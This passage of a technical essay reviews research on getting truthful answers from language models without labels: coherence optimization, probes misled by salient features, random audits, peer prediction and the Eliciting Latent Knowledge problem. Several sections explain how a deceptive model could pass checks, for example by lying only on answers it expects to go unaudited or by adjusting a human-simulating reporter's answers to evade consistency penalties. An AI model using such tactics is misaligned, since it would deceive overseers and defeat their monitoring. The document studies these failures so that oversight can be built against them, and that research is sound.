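Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such searches find the truth. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by its joint probability under the model's prior. For answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, this is

*χ* = log₂ *P*(*y*₁) + log₂ *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) + log₂ *P*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂) + …

An efficient code can store a message of probability *P* in about −log₂ *P* bits, so −*χ* is the length of the shortest description of the whole set. Answers that follow from a few shared facts have a shorter description than unrelated or conflicting ones, because the early answers make the later ones easy to guess.

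In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% never use it, and they split evenly between mustard and another sauce for burgers and, independently, between ketchup and another sauce for chips. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but the probability of both together is only 17.5%, or 2.51 bits. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, or 1.74 bits, so it is the most coherent pair.

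The example also shows that the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate, even when the prior is exactly right. If the task is to predict a random person's habits, "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" is the pair most likely to be completely right, but it gets only 30% of individual answers right on average, compared with 35% for "mustard, ketchup".

ICM's score resembles *χ*, but it predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. This can weaken the prior's influence. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to "true" having its usual meaning in a batch of labels and 10% to "true" and "false" being swapped. The truthful set is then nine times as probable as its reverse, however many labels there are. But in a batch of 100, the other 99 labels show which convention is in use, so the model predicts each label about equally well either way, and ICM's score would barely distinguish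 the two sets. Starting ICM with wrong labels has a moderate effect, which suggests that real models don't adapt to a swapped meaning so readily.

To find coherent sets, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. They show that Gibbs sampling with just two questions is the same procedure as a debate in which two sides keep rewriting their arguments in response to each other.

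### The proved bound and the conjecture

The theorems in the paper concern an overseer who does have some ground truth. She knows the correct answers to *N* questions drawn at random from a larger set, and wants answers to all of them. Choosing whatever matches her sample would leave the other answers undetermined. She therefore picks the set that maximises accuracy on the sample minus a penalty that grows with description length. If the correct answers take *L* bits to describe under the prior, then with probability 1 − *δ* her chosen set has an accuracy of at least

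1 − √( (4*L* + 2 log₂ *e* + 2 log₂(1/*δ*)) / *N* ).

The guarantee is weak unless the prior already assigns the correct answers probabilities close to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and *δ* = 0.05. If the prior typically gives the correct answer a probability of 71%, each answer adds half a bit to *L*, for a total of 500 bits. The overseer would then need about 8,000 labels, eight times the number of questions, to guarantee even 50% accuracy. If the prior gives each correct answer a probability of about 99.3%, *L* is only 10 bits, and 1,000 labels are enough to guarantee 77% accuracy.

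A further theorem shows that, among all penalties of this kind, a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. The result applies only to bad outcomes so unlikely that log₂(1/*δ*) is much larger than the description length. Qiu and colleagues stress that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they didn't compare this penalty with others experimentally.

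They recommend a pretrained language model as the closest available prior, but the theorem doesn't show that it is close. Pretraining fits a model to what people write, which is a good guide to the truth about capital cities but a worse one where a misconception is common or nobody has written down the right answer.

None of this yet covers an overseer with no labels at all. For her, the paper relies on an identity and a conjecture. If *B* stands for the answers in the model's training data and *A* for its new answers, the rules of probability give

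*P*(*A* | *B*) × *P*(*B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*).

*P*(*B*) is fixed, so choosing new answers that are probable given the training data is the same as choosing answers that are simple in themselves and make the training data easy to predict. In this sense the training data can act as labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable number of new questions, maximising coherence alone leads to the same answers as the method with labels. Their argument assumes, without proof, that a model's loss falls roughly in line with gains in its accuracy. They say their theorems don't depend on the conjecture, but an overseer without ground truth would need it to be true.

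### Two preliminary tests

Qiu and colleagues tried Gibbs sampling on grade-school maths with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each run covered 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. In the best setting, each round kept a quarter of the answers as examples and redrew the rest. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the end.

The paper also reports an average peak of 45.9%, apparently the average of each run's best round, which nobody could identify without the correct answers. In a second version of the experiment, the final figure was 44.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy on problems not used in the sampling rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, which is better evidence of a real improvement. The model's published score on the same kind of problem is 44.4%, so the method may have recovered an existing ability rather than created a new one.

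With coherence alone, the answers also sometimes collapsed into a narrow range in early trials, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original prompt instead of the current set.

In the other test, GPT-5 solved groups of about five related advanced maths problems, either honestly or under instructions to write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too weak to check the work, then scored them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when Qwen scored each one separately by its probability, but the honest ones scored higher when the score was how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately.

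Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which makes it fit poorly with solutions to related problems. They also claim that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because GPT-5 had no reason to make its errors match. A model trained against the score could use the same false theorem in all five solutions. Qiu and colleagues note that the result may not extend to deception that arises naturally or through training.

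### The "coherent but false" objection

A conspiracy theory can be coherent too, but Qiu and colleagues argue that most false systems get a lower coherence score than the truth because they conflict with the great deal of knowledge a pretrained model already contains. They expect this protection to improve as models reason better and notice contradictions that are harder to find.

The model's prior is a good reply to the claim that every consistent answer set scores the same. A consistent set that places Paris in Spain passes a logical check as well as the true set does, but it is far less probable under a pretrained prior. The prior is less useful against small falsehoods. If a set's only false claim is that a company's drug trial had no serious side effects, little in the training data conflicts with it.

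The paper also gives a condition for success: the true set must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior. The authors accept that the search may settle on a coherent but false set if this condition fails. But this can happen even when the condition holds, because the search looks for the set with the shortest description, and the true set can be shorter than average without being the shortest. Suppose a prior gives one false set a probability of 0.2, the true set 0.1, and 700 other sets 0.001 each. The true set takes 3.3 bits and the average set about 7.8, so the condition holds easily, but the search still prefers the false set because it takes only 2.3 bits.

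A false answer set is most likely to be chosen when it follows a rule that the model can apply more easily than it can judge truth. Suppose a model labels answers to hard problems, and each prompt mentions what a professor thinks. The model gives a 90% chance that the labels are about correctness and 10% that they are about agreement with the professor. It can predict correctness with only 80% confidence per problem, but agreement with 99%. With 10 problems, the best set of labels for correctness has a probability of about 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or 0.097, and the set for agreement about 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.090. With 11 problems the figures are 0.077 and 0.090, so the labels for agreement become the more coherent set. This happens because the prior's preference for correctness is applied only once, while the model's greater uncertainty about correctness lowers that set's relative probability with every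 added problem.

Qiu and colleagues saw something similar with style. They ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost a job. Although the emotional style suited only a quarter of the questions, the scientific answers drifted towards it, until the model was describing photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". They chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style, not correctness.

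### Features that stand out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests in which truth wasn't the easiest pattern to find. They ran contrast-consistent search, other probes and bootstrapped prompting, but not ICM itself, because bootstrapping had given labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

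In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions at random, so it was unrelated to which was right. When the feature was a professor's agreement, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Following the professor is reasonable, since in ordinary text a professor's answer is often right. But the model could not learn from unlabelled data that this professor was right only half the time.

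Another test used politicians' statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers tracked political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better.

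These results count against the idea that a pretrained prior reliably favours truth, and they show that stating the question in the prompt may not be enough to make it do so. The tests used Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, which answered without written reasoning. They therefore don't settle what stronger models would do, or address the claim that better reasoning makes false patterns less coherent.

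### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Many uses of these methods involve rare events. Nearly all the programs that an overseer checks for malicious code will be harmless, and she can't balance the sample without knowing which ones are malicious. This imbalance is a particular problem for contrast-consistent search. Before training, the method subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" version and the average "no" activation from each "no" version, so that the probe doesn't just learn to tell the two words apart. If every claim in the sample is true, every "yes" version is true, and the subtraction should remove much of the signal for truth along with the signal for the word.

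Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 on the ranking measure used for the lie detectors (guessing scores 0.5).

The maths results were less regular. Probes did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but when all the solutions were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as with balanced data. This surprised the researchers, because the subtraction should do equal harm in both cases.

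Some questions have no answer that the model could know, and a good method should assign low confidence to any answer to them. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms, scored them with Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim in the same way, and it approaches 100% if opinions get similar, middling scores while the maths scores spread widely. Some methods separated right from wrong maths well, with scores above 0.8 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, but none reached 60% on this measure, which means they assigned about as much confidence to opinions as to maths. The mixture is artificial, and some methods partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

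The paper tests two remedies. One combines up to 256 probes, since some of them may track truth even if the most prominent feature is something else. The other combines unlabelled hard questions with an easy task whose answers are known, comparing the sizes of numbers. The known answers should steer the probe away from features unrelated to truth. Both remedies helped on some tests, and the combined probes helped with the politicians' statements, but neither remedy was reliable.

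On the malicious commands, the best result with unbalanced data came from a probe trained only on the easy task. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where contrast-consistent search had scored 0.75 on balanced data. Without labelled commands, an overseer couldn't have told which of these probes to trust.

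## Using a few verified answers to rule out consistent falsehoods

A few labelled commands would have helped the overseer decide which probe to trust. Such labels are anchors, answers she can check against ground truth and use to test the rest. One anchor can rule out a false set of answers, however consistent, but only if the true set contains a different answer to that question.

The crate in the earlier example holds medicine and left port in May, and the buyer hasn't paid. A model that answers "no" to all six questions is consistent but wrong about five of them. If the overseer checks only whether the buyer has paid, the model passes, because "no" is correct. If she opens the crate instead, she catches the model, because this check eliminates all four consistent sets of answers in which there is no medicine. Three other false sets remain, so a model that answers correctly about the medicine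 but lies about the date would still pass.

Inconclusive evidence has to meet a similar condition. Evidence *E* separates two sets of answers, *S* and *S*′, only if

*P*(*E* | *S*) ≠ *P*(*E* | *S*′).

The odds between the two sets are then multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities. If the probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, and further consistency checks can't help because both sets pass them.

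### An uncheckable claim with three checkable consequences

Suppose a model again claims that the drug trial stopped because the company ran out of money, when the real reason was a patient's seizure. This time the overseer can't check the directors' reasons, but she can check three things that she would expect if the model were right:

- the company's bank balance was too low to pay for another month of the trial;
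- the company sent the regulator no urgent safety report that month;
- the company cut its other research too.

All three are false. She asks the model about each in a separate query before she looks anything up. If the model answers truthfully, its answers conflict with its claim about the money, and a consistency check finds the conflict without any audit. If it answers to fit the claim, it passes the consistency check, but she will find a false answer by looking up any one of the three. It could also offer an excuse, such as that the company had money but was keeping it for a lawsuit. That excuse is a new claim, which she can check by looking for the lawsuit.

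The consistency check thus lets the overseer test a claim that they can't audit directly. But this works only because the claim's consequences are false. If the company had also been short of money, its bank statements would have fitted both explanations. A true consequence doesn't prove the claim either, since another explanation may predict it equally well.

Most such implications are only probable. Suppose each of the three findings has a probability of 0.9 if the company stopped for lack of money and 0.3 if it stopped because of the seizure, and that the findings are independent given the reason. Three true findings would multiply the odds in favour of the money explanation by 27, and three false ones would divide them by 343. Two true and one false would multiply the odds by only about 1.3, which would barely change the overseer's estimate, while one true and two false would divide them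 by about 16.

### How many answers to audit

When many answers are checkable, the overseer can audit a random sample. If a share *q* of the answers in the audited pool is false, the probability that *n* checks miss all of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| False answers in the pool | 20 checks miss them all | 50 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.005 | 29 |
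| 1% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2,995 |

These figures assume a large pool. Random audits are good at catching a model that lies often but will probably miss a single important lie. Consistency checks can improve the odds by forcing a lying model to give more false answers. If one false answer among 1,000 requires nine other false answers to support it, and all ten can be checked, the chance that 50 random checks find at least one rises from 5% to about 40%.

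One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lied, because honest models also make mistakes. Suppose an honest model gets 2% of answers wrong and a dishonest one gets 10% wrong. If the overseer checks 50 answers and accuses the model of lying when four or more are wrong, she will wrongly accuse the honest model about 2% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 75% of the time.

The calculation fails if the model can distinguish checkable answers from uncheckable ones. Suppose the overseer can check 300 of 1,000 answers, and the model gives 100 false answers, all among the other 700. One answer in ten is false overall, but *q* is zero among the answers she can check, so checking all 300 finds none of the false answers. If the model distinguishes the two kinds slightly less well and three of the 300 checkable answers are false, 50 checks still miss all three with probability 0.58.

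To avoid this, the overseer could choose what to audit only after the model has answered, and occasionally pay for an expensive investigation of a question that looks uncheckable. She could also include questions that look uncheckable but whose answers she already has. A model that lies only where it expects no audit must still keep those lies consistent with its true answers elsewhere. If the uncheckable claims have no checkable consequences, this is easy, and neither audits nor consistency checks can expose the lies.

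### When audits work better alone

When audits are expensive, a scheme can audit a few answers and use peer prediction to score the others. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this combination can require more audits than a scheme without peer prediction. Their main example is a class of students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants who can grade some of them reliably.

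A student can judge an essay by reading it carefully, which takes effort, or by an easily checked cue such as the number of grammatical mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, the cue takes no effort to check, has no relation to quality and looks the same to every student.

Gao and colleagues consider peer-prediction methods that work for any group of three or more and don't require the designer to know the statistics of the signals. Such a method bases payments only on the reports. If the easy cue has the same statistics as careful readings, reports of either kind earn the same payments. Careful reading takes more effort, so every student does better if they all use the cue. For any such method, therefore, there are settings in which an equilibrium with useless reports leaves everyone better off than honest reporting does.

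An overseer with trusted graders can audit each report with probability *p* and pay the student for agreeing with the trusted grade. For reports that she doesn't audit, the hybrid scheme pays by peer prediction and the simpler scheme pays a fixed amount. Under the simpler scheme, honesty is worth the effort once *p* exceeds

*c* / (*H* − *L*),

where *c* is the cost of careful reading, and *H* and *L* are the average audit payments for careful reading and for using the cue.

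The schemes can differ widely, as in the earlier example of two reviewers looking for serious errors in documents. When the score is their agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, honest reviewers average 0.18, while reviewers who both go by page count average 0.5. Suppose the trusted reviewer is as accurate as an honest one, audits use the same score, and the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.045 points. With audits alone, reviewers who go by page count average zero, so honest reviewing is the better strategy if the overseer audits more than 0.045/0.18, or 25%, of the documents.

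In the hybrid scheme, honest reviewers earn an average of 0.18 − 0.045 = 0.135 whatever the audit rate *p*, and reviewers who go by page count earn an average of 0.5(1 − *p*). Honest reviewers therefore earn more only if she audits more than 73% of documents. She would have to audit about 80% to make one reviewer abandon page count while the other still uses it. Paying ten times as much for audited agreement lowers the thresholds, but the hybrid still requires auditing 17% of documents, compared with 2.5% for audits alone.

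Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that when effort costs nothing and there are no audits, it is an equilibrium for all reporters to use the cue, and this pays better than honesty. Then, to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone, the hybrid needs at least as many audits as a scheme using audits alone needs to make honesty each reporter's best choice whatever the others do. They show that this holds for every method of this type they knew of, given a cue that is equally likely to take each value and a particular audit payment. For methods that also collect predictions, they assume a symmetric scoring rule. Audits alone do better because they only have to motivate one person at a time, while the hybrid has to outweigh the rewards of coordinating with a group.

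Audits alone have some practical support. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

How much the result matters for language models depends on what the overseer wants to prevent. In the example, honest reviewers don't need audits to remain honest, because a reviewer who switched to page count while the other stayed honest would see her average payment fall from 0.135 to zero. The 73% is needed to make honesty pay better than both reviewers switching together. Students would find such a switch hard to arrange, but training can change all of a model's answers together. However, the theorem only compares payments and doesn't show that training would lead an initially honest policy to the page-count rule.

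The theorem also leaves out learning. Students already know how to read an essay and only need a reason to do it. A fixed reward for unaudited answers gives a model no information about how to improve them, while a consistency reward gives it some, possibly misleading, information.

### Replies to the cheap-cue result

The proof treats the careful signal and the low-effort cue symmetrically. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) tries to break this symmetry by assuming that people who make an effort can predict what people who make less effort will say, but not the reverse. For example, someone who has graded an essay carefully can estimate the grade another person would give it after a quick glance, and people who have looked up the answer to a question also know that most people would answer "Florida". The method therefore asks experts for their own answer and, optionally, a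 prediction of the less informed answers, which it can use to reward expertise.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) also discusses the result, pointing out that when effort is free, any audit rate above zero produces an honest equilibrium, so by this measure peer prediction is worth zero audits. It still describes the objection as potentially very strong, because cues that take little effort to observe are common in practice.

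The assumption about experts may be easier to use with models than with people. An overseer who suspects that instances are judging documents by length could give a new instance only the page counts and see how well it predicts their answers. If it predicts them almost perfectly, she has found the cue. But she has to guess which cue to test, and a careful instance might fail to predict the answers if it isn't told that the others are using that cue.

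Another approach, proposed by de Alfaro and others in 2015 and described by Gao and colleagues, arranges students in a hierarchy. Trusted graders check the students at the top, and each lower layer is scored against the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does each layer below in turn, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. Students are no longer rewarded for coordinating on a cue, but they need to know which layer they are in. An overseer could arrange queries in the same way, provided that training the lower layers didn't change the answers at the top.

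Experiments with people provide little evidence of how well these schemes work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts and finds it unconvincing, partly because every group's forecasts were worse than random guessing.

### A reporter that says what a human would believe

Trusted graders can check any essay, but people may be unable to check answers to the most important questions about a powerful AI system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the worst case, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given plan is carried out. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. A predictor that forecasts the resulting video correctly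 must have represented the trick somewhere, so the aim is to extract that information.

To do this, people add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenarios simple enough that they can be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and answers with that.

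The honest reporter and the human simulator agree on every question that people can answer correctly, so none of those questions separates them. They disagree when a plan fools the people watching, but then the people can't supply the right label. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the training data better than the honest reporter.

One way to get better anchors is to have somebody operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the outcome. The operator has information that the observers lack, so a reporter that simulates an observer will sometimes be wrong. But a reporter can still pass by working out what any person could have concluded with enough thought. It would then report every trick a human operator could invent but miss tricks based on physics that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues expect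 the same problem when AI assistants help the operator, since the assistants may be unable to explain everything the predictor has learned using a practical amount of resources.

### Consistency checks on the human simulator

Consistency checks are a plausible way to expose the human simulator, which handles each scenario separately and may give inconsistent answers. In a numerical example from Christiano and colleagues, a harmless-looking step in a plan often leads to tampering with the camera. When the step is present, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond. People don't understand the step and would assign 1% to each. The diamond looks safe if either occurs, so the predictor forecasts about a 50% chance that it will look safe.

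The human simulator explains this forecast as a person would. When the diamond looks safe, it treats tampering and a successful defence as about equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time overall. But it rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time, but it does so less than 1% of the time. The direct translator reports the two events 49% and 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if they are independent. An overseer could therefore penalise reporters for the strange negative correlation.

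A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by starting from the human simulator's answers, finding correlations that would seem suspicious to a person, and adjusting the answers to remove them while still matching the video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

Cheating also has to be easier than honesty, or training might produce the honest reporter first. The dishonest reporter has to identify where human expectations are wrong, and running the enormous predictor many times would take a lot of computation. But a much smaller model, perhaps twice the size of the human one, might reveal most of the same errors. If so, the computation needed to cheat would depend on how complicated human beliefs are, while the computation needed for honest translation could grow with the predictor.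 Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that rely on some form of consistency and gives a counterexample to each.

| Proposal | Why an honest reporter should do better | Counterexample |
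|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change abruptly between similar scenarios | As a thief raises a fake screen faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it; the honest answer doesn't | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that should flip the honest answer too |
| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, rerun it, and see whether the other answers make sense | The edit should have realistic effects on the rest of the scenario | The reporter may detect the edit, treat it as a coded description of the hypothetical, and give the answers a person would expect |
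| Reward answers that help another AI, and use consistency to stop the reporter from hiding a code in them | True answers are a simple and useful description of the world | The reporter can put the code in details that the checks leave open, such as events on the dark side of the moon |
| Train several reporters and keep those that agree | Honest reporters should agree with one another | If training favours human simulators, they will agree with one another too |

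Christiano and colleagues would use a group of reporters in the opposite way, treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Training a reporter to match human judgment gives it little incentive to report a false problem that no person would notice, so even a single warning should be taken seriously. This still requires at least one reporter to report the tampering honestly, and it would fail if training rewarded reporters for being alarming or merely for being different.

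They were most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter should be consistent because its answers follow the relationships inside the predictor, whereas a dishonest one is consistent because it searches for answers that will pass the checks. They had no precise definition of a reason for consistency.

They count a proposal as a failure if they can describe any plausible case where it would fail, so the counterexamples don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. In practice, they would still combine the strongest consistency checks they could find with carefully labelled data.

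### Training with anchors and consistency together

Canavan and colleagues recently tried to combine anchors with consistency by training a probe on both easy number comparisons and unlabelled hard questions. In a version that combines many probes, they also used the comparisons to weight each one. A probe's weight is proportional to exp(*A*/0.1), where *A* is its score for ranking true comparisons above false ones, so a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

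The condition for separating two sets of answers suggests why these methods were unreliable. The number comparisons contain no professors or political opinions. They can rule out a probe that responds only to a professor's approval, which would do no better than chance on numbers, but not one that tracks truth when no professor is mentioned and the professor's opinion otherwise. Better anchors would include cases where the professor is wrong, but the overseer would have to suspect the professor's influence to know to choose them. Canavan and colleagues warn that, without labels for the real task, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

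Forecasts provide anchors automatically as their outcomes become known. Yuan and colleagues trained on past outcomes and consistency together and found that GPT-5.1's forecasts improved. This supports combining the two, at least when the anchors and the test questions are of the same kind. It doesn't show whether accuracy on questions that resolve within months would carry over to those that take decades.

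Consistency only loosely links the questions an overseer can check soon to those she can't. Suppose a model gives a new vaccine a 30% chance of passing its trial next year. It puts the chance of widespread use by 2036 at 80% if the vaccine passes and 10% if it doesn't, so the overall chance must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. A dishonest model could say 20% instead of 80% and give an overall figure of 13%, which is just as consistent. Next year's result will test the 30%, but both models agree on that figure, so the overseer can't use the result to determine which is right about 2036. To distinguish them before then, she would need to find an earlier event, such as a large government order, that is more likely under one forecast than the other.
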